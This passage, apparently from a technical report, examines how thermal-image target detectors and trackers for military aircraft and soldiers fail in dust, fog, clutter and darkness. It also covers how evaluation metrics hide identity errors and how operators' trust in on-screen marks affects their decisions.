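Rodger and colleagues then added a class called "long range target" and tested the network on new rural video. It still labelled none of the 5,146 vehicle detections as land vehicles, but it gave 4,701 of them the new label. The evaluators counted that label as wrong, so overall accuracy was 39 percent. Accepting it would raise accuracy to 93 percent. The vague label is much safer than "drone", because it alerts the operator to an object without suggesting what it is. The network still classified 163 of the vehicle detections as false alarms.

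Combining results from successive frames raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Combining them can remove occasional errors, but this network made the same error in frame after frame, usually with a score above 90 percent.

The way such networks calculate scores explains part of the problem. The last step converts a raw score $f_i$ for each class into a share of 100 percent:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

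Softmax converts raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes into a probability of 94 percent for the first. An object that resembles none of the classes might score −5, −8 and −9, and the first class would still get 94 percent, because only the differences between scores matter. A network that uses softmax and was trained only on tanks, trucks and personnel carriers has to label an ambulance as one of them. Many detectors score each class separately and can reject all of them, but an ambulance may still get a high score for "truck". Testers can check for this error by including ambulances, buses and tractors in the test and counting how many receive a military label.

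A familiar object seen from an unfamiliar angle can cause the same problem. The 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* quotes a U.S. Air Force general on an experimental recogniser that did well until the viewing angle changed. It was then correct about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent.

Classes that share parts are easy to confuse. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) found that a network confused cars with small pickups built on the same base, and that infrared images taken at night were a main source of errors. A detector can also fail almost completely on some classes while doing reasonably well on the common ones. In *Thermal-Det* (2026), a detector tested on a dataset of unfamiliar thermal images had an average precision of 37 percent for people and 35 percent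 for cars, but 0.6 percent for motorcycles. A detector trained on that dataset showed the same pattern, so more training of the same kind would probably not fix it.

Telling armed people from unarmed ones needs even more detail. At 500 metres, with 0.1 milliradian per pixel, a 90-centimetre rifle is 18 pixels long and about one pixel wide, and so is a shovel handle or a crutch. At 2 kilometres, the rifle is four or five pixels long and a quarter of a pixel wide. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), which deals with security cameras, attributes false alarms to gun-shaped objects, and misses to poor images or to hands that cover the weapon. A fair test would use images of the same people at each range with a rifle, with a tool and with empty hands. Even a correct "armed" label would not distinguish a fighter from a farmer guarding livestock.

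### Reliance on the background

Poster and colleagues found that a detector trained on the Army's images missed most vehicles pasted elsewhere in the same scene. In a larger experiment, *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) found a similar weakness in detectors trained on everyday colour photographs. It kept the object in each photograph unchanged and replaced the scene around it. Misses rose by 90 to 227 percent across five detectors of different designs.

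Average precision barely reflected this. One fast detector kept 93 percent of its original average precision even though its misses rose by 159 percent. If it had missed 10 objects in 100 before, it would now miss 26. False reports fell by 33 to 61 percent across the five detectors, so an operator would see a cleaner display and might mistake it for an improvement.

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only some of the missed objects, because many of them have no candidate box at all. In the least typical scenes, the share of objects with any candidate box fell by 22.5 percent, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only about 3 percent.

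Pasted objects can look artificial, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted unaltered photographs by how often each object appears in that kind of scene. The detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the least typical fifth than in the middle fifth. Pasting therefore probably did not cause the whole effect, though objects in unusual scenes may also be harder to see for other reasons. Neither experiment used thermal images, so the size of the effect in a military system is unknown.

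Training can reduce the problem. Adding about 11,000 altered images to the training set, some with new backgrounds, cut misses on ordinary photographs by 9 to 21 percent. It also raised the total number of detections by 22 to 36 percent, and some of the extra detections were probably false.

A detector that relies on the background can also report objects that are not there. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that detectors may give a high score to an absent object in a scene where it usually appears. If every armoured vehicle in the training images stood beside an earth bank, the detector could report vehicles on a farm with earth banks. Testers can check for this by erasing the vehicle from an image and seeing whether the detector still reports it.

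### Detail that enhancement adds or removes

When an image is ambiguous, a restoration network fills in the detail that was most likely in its training images. It may turn a patch of noise into a neat outline, or smooth away a faint person. *HalluGen* (2025) points out that such invented detail arises without any attacker. *Language Prompt vs. Image Enhancement* (2026) found that enhancing foggy images could make a detector miss or misclassify objects.

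The effect on detection depends heavily on which network restores the image. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) compared six haze-removal methods on drone images, using a detector trained on clear images. Without haze removal, the detector's mAP was 55.4 percent. The best method raised it to 65.0 percent and the worst lowered it to 47.3 percent. As Lu and colleagues had found with infrared images, cleaner images did not always improve detection. The method that helped detection most ranked second from last on one standard measure of how closely restored images match clear ones. When the detectors were retrained to suit the images, haze removal made much less difference, changing mAP by between −4.9 and +0.9 points from a baseline of 68.0 percent.

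A method that improves detection in fog may still recover only part of the lost performance. In *PhysDNet* (2026), the best network recovered 3.1 of the roughly 5.7 points of detection performance lost to synthetic fog.

Enhancement may also make detection worse in clear conditions. In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) put a haze-removal network in front of a detector. The detector's mAP rose from 49 to 62 percent in fog but fell from 56 to 49 percent in clear images. A simpler version of the same network improved both scores, so the loss in clear images isn't inevitable, but testing only in fog would not have revealed it.

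An operator who checks a mark on the enhanced image may not catch these errors, because the detector used the same image, with the same detail invented or erased. Testers should therefore compare both the raw and the enhanced image with the known scene, and count the objects that appear in only one of the two images.

### Faults in the camera and its window

Dead pixels and dirt usually stay in the same place in the frame while the scene moves behind them. If testers plot the position of every error over a long flight, a dead pixel may appear as a cluster of false detections and a smear on the window as an area with hardly any detections. Other faults are harder to distinguish from real targets. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* notes that streaks from the sensor can be as weak as the target.

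Saturation occurs when a source is so bright that pixels reach their maximum value and show no detail. A fire can also hide objects elsewhere in the image, because many thermal cameras adjust their contrast automatically. If a camera spreads a range of 20 °C over 256 grey levels, a truck 4 °C warmer than the road differs from it by about 51 levels. If a fire stretches the range to 400 °C, the difference shrinks to fewer than three levels. In one recording, Lenhard and colleagues saw a detector lose a drone after a sudden change in contrast, although the drone remained visible.

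Developers can insert faults into good recordings to see how a detector responds. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) simulated broken pixels and lines for spacecraft cameras. Medeiros and colleagues tested alterations that resemble some of these faults. A fully fine-tuned infrared detector scored 94 percent on unaltered images. At the strongest settings, it scored 71 percent with random black and white pixels, 47 percent with artificial frost and 35 percent with excess brightness. A real smear on the sensor window may be milder or worse, so putting measured amounts of dust, water and oil on the actual window would give better evidence.

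### Weather, soil and buried objects

Buried objects show unusually clearly how conditions can determine whether there is anything to detect. A thermal camera can't see through soil, but a buried object changes how quickly the surface above it warms and cools. ERDC, the U.S. Army's engineering research centre, described the detection and false alarm rates of current military sensors for this task as "often unacceptable", and began a multi-year study to find out which conditions mattered.

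Researchers buried two plastic and two metal boxes in a bare plot about 3 metres square in New Hampshire, with their tops 5 or 25 centimetres below the surface. A thermal camera photographed the plot every five minutes, while instruments recorded the weather and the soil. The boxes were often easiest to see near dawn and again after sunset, when they and the soil changed temperature at different rates. By midday the temperature difference had often disappeared. Rain also hid the boxes, because water soaking into the ground evened out the temperatures.

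In *Environmentally Informed Buried Object Recognition*, Bragdon, Truong and Clausen (2022) used 51,240 of these images to train software that judged whether a suspicious patch contained a box. They put images from 131 days in the training set and images from 55 other days in the test set, so near-identical frames could not appear in both. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

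| Input | Training days | Unseen days |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Image, weather and soil data | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The classifier was no better than guessing on new days when it had only images, even though the plot, camera and boxes were the same. Adding air temperature, sunlight, soil moisture, humidity and air pressure appeared to solve the problem. But the researchers also used images from two months when the boxes were not yet buried. Patches from those months presumably contained nothing, so the classifier may have partly learned which weather belonged to those months. A classifier given only the weather data would show how much of the gain came from this.

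Errors were still more common in wet soil and near freezing. The added data also couldn't recover boxes that an earlier stage of the software had missed. For soldiers or civilians on foot, an unmarked path after rain is therefore very weak evidence that the ground is safe. Operating conditions for such a system should include time of day and soil moisture, measured often enough to be useful. In a later phase, ERDC raised concerns that hourly weather data were too coarse.

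### Deliberate deception

All the failures described so far can happen by accident, but people can also cause them on purpose, by interfering with what the sensor records or by tampering with the model before delivery. Tests with random noise don't cover deliberate interference. Suppose one in a billion possible changes to an image would defeat the detector. A test with 1,000 random changes has about a one in a million chance of including one, whereas a capable opponent would search for one. A model that someone has tampered with may also behave normally in every ordinary test.

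An approving authority should therefore require adversarial testing by a team independent of the developer, with enough time and access to look for weaknesses. The authority needs to know what the team tried, what it found and which weaknesses remain, but the details should stay restricted. Retraining can remove old weaknesses and create new ones, so the team needs to test again whenever the model changes.

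## Following a target through gaps and clutter

If dust hides a truck for half a second, a detector does not connect its detections of the truck before and after the gap. A tracker links them under one track number, which steadies the display and removes many false alarms. It also adds errors, because it has to estimate where the truck is while the detector can't find it, and which detection is the truck when it reappears.

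### How boxes become a track

In tracking by detection, the most common approach, the detector first draws boxes around the objects it finds in each frame. The tracker then predicts where each known object should now be, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and decides which tracks to start, continue or drop.

For prediction, most trackers use a Kalman filter. It stores an estimate of each object's position, size and speed in the image, and a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. Between frames, the filter moves the box on at its last estimated speed and increases the uncertainty. When a matching detection arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it. For a single coordinate, the two update equations are

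$$\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K\,(z - \hat{x}^-), \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-$$

Here $\hat{x}^-$ is the predicted position, $P^-$ is its variance and $z$ is the detected position. The gain is $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$, where $R$ is the variance of the detector's error. If the filter predicts pixel 100 with a variance of 16, and the detector reports pixel 105 with a variance of 4, the gain is 0.8. The new estimate is pixel 104, and its variance falls to 3.2.

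*BoT-SORT* (Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky, 2022) gives the full version of the filter, which does the same calculation with matrices for eight numbers per object. It sets the detector's standard error to 5 percent of the box's size in all weather, which is about half a pixel for a vehicle 11 pixels wide. If dust makes the boxes jitter by two or three pixels, the filter gives them too much weight, and its speed estimate becomes erratic just before the filter may have to rely on that estimate.

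Trackers usually match detections to tracks by how much each detected box overlaps each predicted one, choosing the set of pairs with the largest total overlap. Suppose track A overlaps one detection by 0.6 and another by 0.5, while track B overlaps only the first, by 0.5. Pairing A with the first detection would leave B unmatched and give a total of 0.6, so the tracker pairs A with the second and B with the first, for a total of 1.0.

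A track that matches a detection continues, and a confident detection that matches no track starts a new one. A track with no match becomes "lost", and the tracker keeps predicting its position for a while in case the object reappears. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, which is one second of video at 30 frames per second.

### Weak detections, appearance and aircraft motion

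Older trackers discarded every detection box below a confidence threshold. ByteTrack first matches boxes that score above 0.6 to all the tracks, then tries to match the weaker boxes to the tracks still unmatched. It discards any weak box that matches nothing instead of starting a new track from it. On videos of pedestrians, ByteTrack changed the ID number of a person's track 159 times, compared with 291 for SORT, a simpler tracker.

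This second round suits dust well. In the earlier example of a wire that disappeared from the display when the detector's confidence fell, ByteTrack would have kept the wire marked as long as the detector still produced a low-confidence box in the right place.

BoT-SORT builds on ByteTrack and can also match objects by appearance. A second neural network turns the image inside each box into a list of numbers, which the tracker compares with the object's earlier lists. This can save a match when the detected and predicted boxes overlap poorly, but only if they are still fairly close. ByteTrack's second round of matching uses overlap alone, because Zhang and colleagues found appearance unreliable in low-confidence boxes, which often show blurred or partly hidden objects. *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency* (Sun, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports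 that appearance is also weak evidence in thermal video, where pedestrians' silhouettes look nearly interchangeable.

Aircraft motion can make matching by overlap fail. For a camera with 0.1 milliradian per pixel and 30 frames a second, a turn of 2 degrees a second moves the whole scene by about 12 pixels per frame. A vehicle at 2 kilometres is 11 pixels wide, so when the turn begins, its new box doesn't overlap the predicted one. BoT-SORT follows fixed background points between frames to work out how the camera moved, then shifts every prediction to match.

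Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, tested trackers on colour video from a small drone that turned, climbed and accelerated sharply. With the same detector, ByteTrack changed the identity numbers it had assigned to objects 3,136 times, and BoT-SORT did so 1,274 times. BoT-SORT used both appearance and correction for camera motion, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In tests that varied only the correction, turning it on cut identity changes from 1,123 to 583 in one tracker and from 439 to 256 in another, but only from 6,731 to 6,452 in a third.

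The drone did not fly in extreme weather, and the correction for camera motion may well fail in brownout, where dust covers the background points or moves across them. Aharon and colleagues estimate camera motion from the image because they assume no navigation data. A helicopter has motion sensors that dust doesn't affect, and its designers would do better to use those for the correction.

### Three detections in five frames

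Many trackers wait for repeated detections before they show a new track. A typical rule requires three detections in five frames. If the detector finds a target in each frame with probability $p$, independently of the other frames, the chance of confirming it in a given five frames is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Detection per frame | Targets confirmed in five frames |
|---|---|
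| 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |

The rule therefore helps a good detector and hurts a poor one, but a target that stays in view has more chances to be confirmed. If the detector finds a target in 30 percent of frames, six separate sets of five frames, which take one second, confirm at least 66 percent of targets. This assumes that detections are independent, which they rarely are in dust. If a plume completely hides a truck half the time, the detection rate averages 50 percent, but the tracker will confirm the truck almost at once when the plume clears and never while the plume hides it.

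The three-in-five rule removes nearly all random false alarms. If each of the 1,280 cells in an image has a one in 1,000 chance of a false detection in each frame, there are about 138,000 false detections an hour. Requiring detections in the same cell in three out of five frames reduces these to fewer than one false track an hour. However, the tracker has to allow for movement, and the more erratic the motion it tolerates, the more false tracks it produces. If it also accepts a match in any neighbouring cell, the number rises to about 70 an hour.

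The rule does not filter out a hot rock that consistently looks like a vehicle. If the rock looks like a vehicle in 90 percent of frames, the tracker confirms it 99 percent of the time, as it would a real vehicle. An operator may even trust the mark more because it is so steady.

Standard BoT-SORT software shows new tracks before confirming them. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (Chen, 2026) describes a version that withholds them until they are confirmed, because clutter in thermal images often causes detections that last one frame. The overall tracking score rose by only 0.2 points, from 82.4 to 82.5 percent after rounding. Such brief errors have little effect on a score averaged over every box in a video, although each one could put a false mark in front of a crew.

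### When detections stop

While an object is hidden, the tracker usually predicts its position as if its speed and direction were constant. If the object instead accelerates at a constant rate $a$, the predicted position is off by $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ after $t$ seconds. The table uses $a$ = 2 m/s², which is gentle braking for a truck.

| Time without detections | Position error | Error in pixels at 2 km |
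|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 m | 5 |
| 2 seconds | 4 m | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 25 m | 125 |

For example, a truck travelling at 10 metres a second brakes as it enters smoke. It stops after 5 seconds, 25 metres into the smoke. In that time the tracker has moved its mark 50 metres, so the mark is 25 metres beyond the truck, on whatever is there. An error in the estimated speed would add to this.

Designers often set the limit for keeping a lost track in frames, so its length in seconds depends on the camera's frame rate. ByteTrack's 30 frames last 1 second at 30 frames a second and allow an error of 1 metre, but at 10 frames a second they last 3 seconds and allow 9 metres. If the tracker drops the track sooner, an object that reappears gets a new number and is no longer linked to anything the operator had established about it.

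A predicted position looks like an observed one unless the software labels it. ByteTrack does not output lost tracks, whereas BoT-SORT can show predicted boxes to make tracks look continuous. Chen tested how long to show them and got the best score with a single frame. That is a thirtieth of a second in ordinary video, far too short to bridge a gap in dust. Chen also slowed the filter's predicted motion when detections stopped, and made other refinements. Together, the changes raised the score by 0.05 points and cut processing speed from 132 to 95 frames a second. Better prediction evidently made little difference on those videos. At the least, the tracker should label each box as observed or predicted so that the display can show the difference.

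The tracker can also lock onto clutter. As uncertainty about the target's position grows, the tracker accepts matches further from the prediction, and the first match may be burning debris near the edge of the smoke. The debris then produces a detection in every frame, so the track looks more reliable than it did on the truck. ByteTrack's second matching round adds to this risk because it accepts low-confidence detections that are close enough to the predicted position.

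### When two objects exchange identities

Two similar trucks drive towards each other and meet in smoke. A few seconds later, one comes out on each side. They may have passed each other, or both may have turned back. Their positions before and after the smoke fit both explanations, and if the trucks look alike in the thermal image, their appearance can't be used to tell them apart. A tracker that assumes constant speed and direction will assign track numbers as if the trucks had passed each other. If they actually turned back, their track numbers will be swapped.

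When a tracker swaps the track numbers of two vehicles, the consequences are worst if a person has already approved one of them. The software stores the approval under the track number, so after the swap it applies to a truck that nobody has examined, and the display does not show the change.

A related error contributed to the loss of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes had given the airliner track number 4474, and the ship's crew had misidentified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. According to *The Fog of War*, a U.S. Navy history (Cox, 2018), the ship's computer then linked the airliner to another ship's track, number 4131, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet. The cruiser's own radar showed the airliner climbing.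 The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides had noticed that track 4131 wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft, according to a case study from the U.S. Naval Institute. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The case involved radar operators and a shared numbering system, not a camera, and the crew had made serious mistakes before the number changed. It still shows how a correct answer about a track number can mislead someone who is thinking of a particular aircraft.

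In a safer design, the software cancels the approval when a track passes close to a similar object or goes too long without detections, and the operator has to look again. The error growth above suggests a time limit for gaps in detection. On a road with vehicles 10 metres apart, an unmodelled acceleration of 2 m/s² produces a prediction error of 5 metres, half the distance to the next vehicle, in about 2.2 seconds.

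### What tracking scores hide

Three measures dominate published results. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) adds up the missed objects, false detections and identity switches over all frames, and compares the total with the number of true boxes:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{false detections} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true boxes}}$$

An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives an object a different track number from the one it had when last found. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) can be negative because errors can outnumber the ground-truth boxes.

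IDF1 pairs each real object with at most one track for the whole video. Boxes that agree within those pairs count as correct, and all others count as errors:

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{unmatched true boxes} + \text{unmatched reported boxes}}$$

In *HOTA*, Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020) proposed higher order tracking accuracy to balance detection and association. At a given overlap threshold, it is the square root of the product of a detection score and an association score, and the final figure is the average over 19 thresholds. The association score measures how well each correct detection's track matches its real object over the whole video. One component of this score is association precision, the share of the track's boxes that belong to that object.

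The table applies these measures to three invented videos of 100 frames, in which the detector makes no mistakes and the only error happens halfway through.

| What happens halfway | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Association precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck's track breaks and restarts under a new number | 99% | 50% | 71% | 100% |
| Two trucks exchange numbers | 99% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| A truck disappears and its track continues on a car that has just appeared | 100% | 50% | 71% | 50% |

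The third video gets a perfect MOTA score even though the track number passes from an approved truck to an unexamined car. MOTA counts an error when an object's number changes, but not when that number passes to another object. The identity errors it does count barely affect the score. Luiten and colleagues found that, among the ten best trackers on a standard pedestrian benchmark in 2020, detection errors outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to one.

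IDF1 and HOTA both penalise the error, but they give the third video the same score as the first, where the operator only has to identify the truck again. Of the four measures, only association precision separates the broken track from the two dangerous cases, so an approving authority should ask for it specifically. None of the measures distinguishes observed boxes from predicted ones, so a predicted box that happens to land on the object counts as a success.

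Real thermal video shows the same gap between scores. TP-MOT, a current pedestrian-tracking benchmark, has 9,000 thermal frames from five urban intersections, recorded at 10 frames a second. Sun and colleagues compared trackers on six of its 30 videos, using the same detector.

| Tracker | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 98% | 82% |
| ByteTrack | 92% | 77% |
| BoT-SORT | 92% | 76% |
| OC-SORT | 91% | 57% |

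OC-SORT, a variant designed for irregular motion and short gaps, has nearly the same MOTA as ByteTrack, but its IDF1 is 20 points lower. SORT, the simplest of the four trackers, did best. The comparison isn't quite even, because Sun and colleagues had added a step to SORT that restores a person's old ID number after a gap of up to seven frames, but its IDF1 fell only to 81 percent with that step turned off.

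Rejoining broken tracks after the video had ended raised SORT's IDF1 from 82 to 85 percent. Distance was the most useful clue. Without it, rejoining made the result worse than leaving the tracks broken. Analysts reviewing a recording could use this method, but a crew in flight can't wait for the end of the video. The detection scores are also unlikely to carry over to new places, since the training videos come from the same small set of intersections.

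### Better detector or better tracker

In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of tracker matters when visibility falls. They added synthetic fog to colour videos of small drones, using a neural network to estimate the distance to each part of the scene. They trained detectors of three sizes on clear images, foggy images or an equal mix of both, then passed the detections to two trackers, ByteTrack and BoT-SORT. The table shows each tracker's MOTA averaged over four videos and the three detector sizes.

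| Detector's training images | Clear video, ByteTrack | Clear video, BoT-SORT | Heaviest fog, ByteTrack | Heaviest fog, BoT-SORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 69% | 69% | 10% | 8% |
| Half foggy | 81% | 81% | 49% | 47% |
| All foggy | 77% | 77% | 51% | 49% |

In the heaviest fog, fog-aware training raised MOTA by about 40 points, while changing the tracker changed it by about two. Pouladi and colleagues conclude that the detector's robustness mattered more than the choice of tracker. Most errors were missed detections, and a tracker has nothing to link when the detector misses the drone.

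The conclusion is sound for MOTA but less so for identity. In one video with moderate fog, using the same fog-trained detector, ByteTrack scored 97 percent on MOTA and 98 percent on IDF1, while BoT-SORT scored 91 percent on MOTA and 40 percent on IDF1. Fog may have hidden the background points that BoT-SORT uses to correct for camera motion, though the study did not test this.

Removing the fog before detection helped detectors trained on clear images, but not reliably. In the heaviest fog in one video, the largest of these detectors found nothing and scored 0 percent. After fog removal, it produced so many false detections that its score fell to −58 percent. The fog was simulated, with the weaknesses described earlier, so it is uncertain how large the gains would be in real fog.

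Tracking performance also depended heavily on the detector in Chen's results on 98 thermal test videos of drone swarms. With BoT-SORT unchanged, HOTA ranged from 52 to 84 percent across detectors and image sizes. Average precision was a poor guide to tracking performance. Two detectors with nearly equal average precision, 43 and 42 percent, gave HOTA scores of 52 and 82 percent.

One reason may be that average precision ignores the order of the frames. A detector that misses every fifth frame and one that misses 6 seconds in every 30 both find the target 80 percent of the time. A tracker easily bridges the single-frame gaps, but over a 6-second gap an unmodelled acceleration of 2 m/s² puts its predicted position off by 36 metres. Tests of a detector meant for tracking should therefore record how long each gap lasts as well as the share of frames it misses.

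## Presenting detections to aircrew and dismounted soldiers

Designers often rely on the operator to judge whether a track marked on the display is real, and so to catch the software's mistakes. This is reasonable in clear air, where an operator who sees a mark on an empty field can look at the field. In dust or darkness, the operator may have only the image the detector has already processed. If a rock looks like a truck in that image, it may well fool the operator too.

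Dust can remove most of the protection an operator provides by screening out false marks, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose half the marks on a display are correct. In clear air, the operator accepts 95 percent of the correct marks and 10 percent of the false ones, so about 90 percent of the accepted marks are correct. In dust, the operator can hardly tell them apart and accepts 90 percent of the correct marks and 80 percent of the false ones. Only 53 percent of the accepted marks are then correct, barely more than the 50 percent that would result from accepting every mark.

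### Trusting a mark too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to believe a machine's output over other evidence, including what one sees directly. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, attributes it to a false belief that software surpasses human abilities. An operator with this bias may believe the system when it marks a rock as a target, or assume a field is empty because the system marked nothing there. Complacency is failing to check the output at all, for example because the system has been right all week.

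Marks can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on marked objects and miss unmarked ones. The opposite problem is disuse, when operators ignore the marks or switch the system off after enough false alarms, as Ratches warned. Improving the detector reduces disuse but probably makes complacency worse, because people have little reason to keep checking a system that is rarely wrong.

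Much of the evidence on tunnelling comes from medicine. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reviews earlier work and reports that conspicuous computer marks can draw surgeons and radiologists away from other important information. The marks can also lead people to stop searching too early, especially when targets are rare, as they usually are in flight (see the earlier base-rate calculation).

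### An experiment with boxes and glows

The same paper reports a U.S. Army experiment on whether a less conspicuous mark would help. Forty soldiers, with an average age of 22, sat wearing virtual-reality headsets and guarded a simulated checkpoint. In each trial, a figure in camouflage walked towards them from 50 or 100 metres away, and they had to decide whether to let it pass as a friend or shoot it as an enemy. The camouflage ranged from a purely friendly or enemy pattern to a nearly even blend of the two. The soldiers also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window.

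Each soldier did 24 trials with a yellow box around the figure, 24 with a soft yellow glow and 24 with no mark. The simulated software always marked the approaching figure, but it also marked about a third of the civilians walking around, which put three or four false marks in view at a time. The marks did not show who was friendly.

Neither style helped soldiers look at the figure sooner or make fewer mistakes about whose side it was on. They decided slightly later with the box, although the mark was meant to save time. The figure was 25 metres away when they decided, compared with 27.7 metres with no mark.

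Soldiers liked the glow least, giving it an average frustration score of 45 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 38 for the box and 36 for no mark. Those who found the glow more frustrating also made more mistakes in telling friend from enemy, although the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Several said it made their eyes uncomfortable. The researchers had given the glow a grainy texture to imitate current headsets, and they suspected that this made it flicker. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that particular glow than against soft highlighting in general, which had done well in earlier experiments with still images.

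The soldiers reported 87.5 percent of the civilians in the windows, and overall the marks made no clear difference. In half the trials, the civilian appeared only while the soldier was looking at the approaching figure. With the glow, soldiers reported 81 percent of these civilians, compared with 90 percent of those who appeared on a timer, which was the one tentative sign of tunnelling.

These results are weak evidence that marks are useless or that they are harmless. The figure always came from one of four places, so soldiers hardly needed help to find it. The civilian appeared in about 80 percent of trials and kept moving, whereas tunnelling is most dangerous when the unmarked object is unexpected. With three or four false marks for every correct one, soldiers may also have learned to ignore the marks. The analysis left out trials in which a soldier never looked at the figure or took more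 than five seconds to look at it, and those may be the trials in which a mark would have helped most. However, the share of trials left out was similar with and without marks.

The experiment also couldn't measure how soldiers behave when software misses the main target, because the simulated software never missed it. The experiment didn't include dust, smoke or darkness either.

Friendly forces risk being mistaken for enemies whatever the display looks like. Soldiers misidentified 31 percent of friendly figures as enemies but only 15 percent of enemies as friends, and they tended to choose "enemy" when the camouflage was ambiguous. Dust makes nearly everyone look ambiguous. A mark labelled "person" gives a soldier no reason to resist the tendency to see an enemy, and a red or flashing mark might strengthen it.

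### What happened when soldiers wore a headset in the field

The Army has also tested a complete headset, though not specifically its target marks. The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), made by Microsoft, combined thermal and low-light cameras with a see-through display, and could show the view from a soldier's weapon sight. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it. In May and June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, carried out two 72-hour missions with version 1.0 and a third with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired at targets by day and night with each set of equipment.

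The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, observed the trial. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* reports that the company was more successful on its missions with its existing equipment. On a range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with the headset and engaged them more slowly. Their complaints included poor performance in low light, limited peripheral vision and an inability to distinguish friend from foe.

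Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. Of those who felt discomfort, 80 percent said it began within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022). Even if a mark works well for seated volunteers, a soldier who has taken off the headset because of nausea cannot see it.

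The test office's public summary gives no hit counts or engagement times, and three missions are a small sample. The trial is still better evidence of how a headset affects soldiers in the field than the virtual-reality experiment is, because soldiers in the trial had to move, shoot and stay on a mission for days while wearing it.

The Army redesigned the headset as version 1.2 but never ran an operational test of it. DOT&E observed only events run by the programme office in 2024, including one with two infantry squads. The Army then cancelled the operational assessment planned for April 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the Army doesn't intend to test, produce or field any version. Nearly 10,000 headsets are obsolete and will stay in storage, according to a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky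 IVAS goggles, report reveals*.

Anduril and Rivet are developing the rival designs described earlier for the replacement programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. Anduril's first version has display glasses for daytime use and a bar of night sensors that folds down over them. In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), company manager Quay Barnett says this design isn't the right solution for night use. The next version will use digital displays closer to the eye, with a field of view he says will be about 70 percent larger than that of current night-vision systems.

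Army Rangers tried the first version of the SBMC system in August 2026, and Anduril plans to deliver 170 prototypes of the next version for tests in early 2027. The available performance claims come from Anduril, which was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments. Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program* reported in June that a House subcommittee wants the GAO to examine the programme. DOT&E plans to cover it in future annual reports.

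### Why a cockpit needs a different display

Aircrew and soldiers on foot may use the same detector, but they have different opportunities to check its output.

| | Aircrew | Soldier on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Where marks appear | Usually on a fixed panel | On a head-worn display or weapon sight |
| What makes marks hard to use | Vibration, and having to look away from the window | Delay between head movement and image |
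| Who else can check | Another crew member, often using the same sensor | Often nobody nearby with the same view |
| Time to act | Seconds near the ground | Seconds in a firefight, minutes from a hidden post |
| Main limits on equipment | Panel space and the crew's attention | Battery life and weight |

Vibration limits how much detail is worth putting on a cockpit display. If it moves a panel by 1 millimetre relative to a pilot's eyes 70 centimetres away, the image shifts by about 5 arcminutes, five times the finest detail a person with normal sight can resolve. A thick box would remain visible, but a small label or confidence figure could be unreadable.

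A second pilot can watch the sensor image while the first flies, which helps because the pilots in the Yuma trials had little attention to spare for it. But if both pilots look at the same thermal image, their judgments aren't independent, and both may mistake a dust edge for a wall.

The aircraft also keeps closing on the obstacle while the crew checks a mark. In the earlier example, the software had to detect a wire at 185 metres for a crew approaching at 40 knots. If the pilot spends two more seconds comparing the mark with the raw image, the required distance rises to about 226 metres. Near the ground, it therefore makes sense for crews to respond to an obstacle mark before checking it, because the only consequence of a false mark is usually a broken-off approach. Crews should check a mark on a possible target before responding to it.

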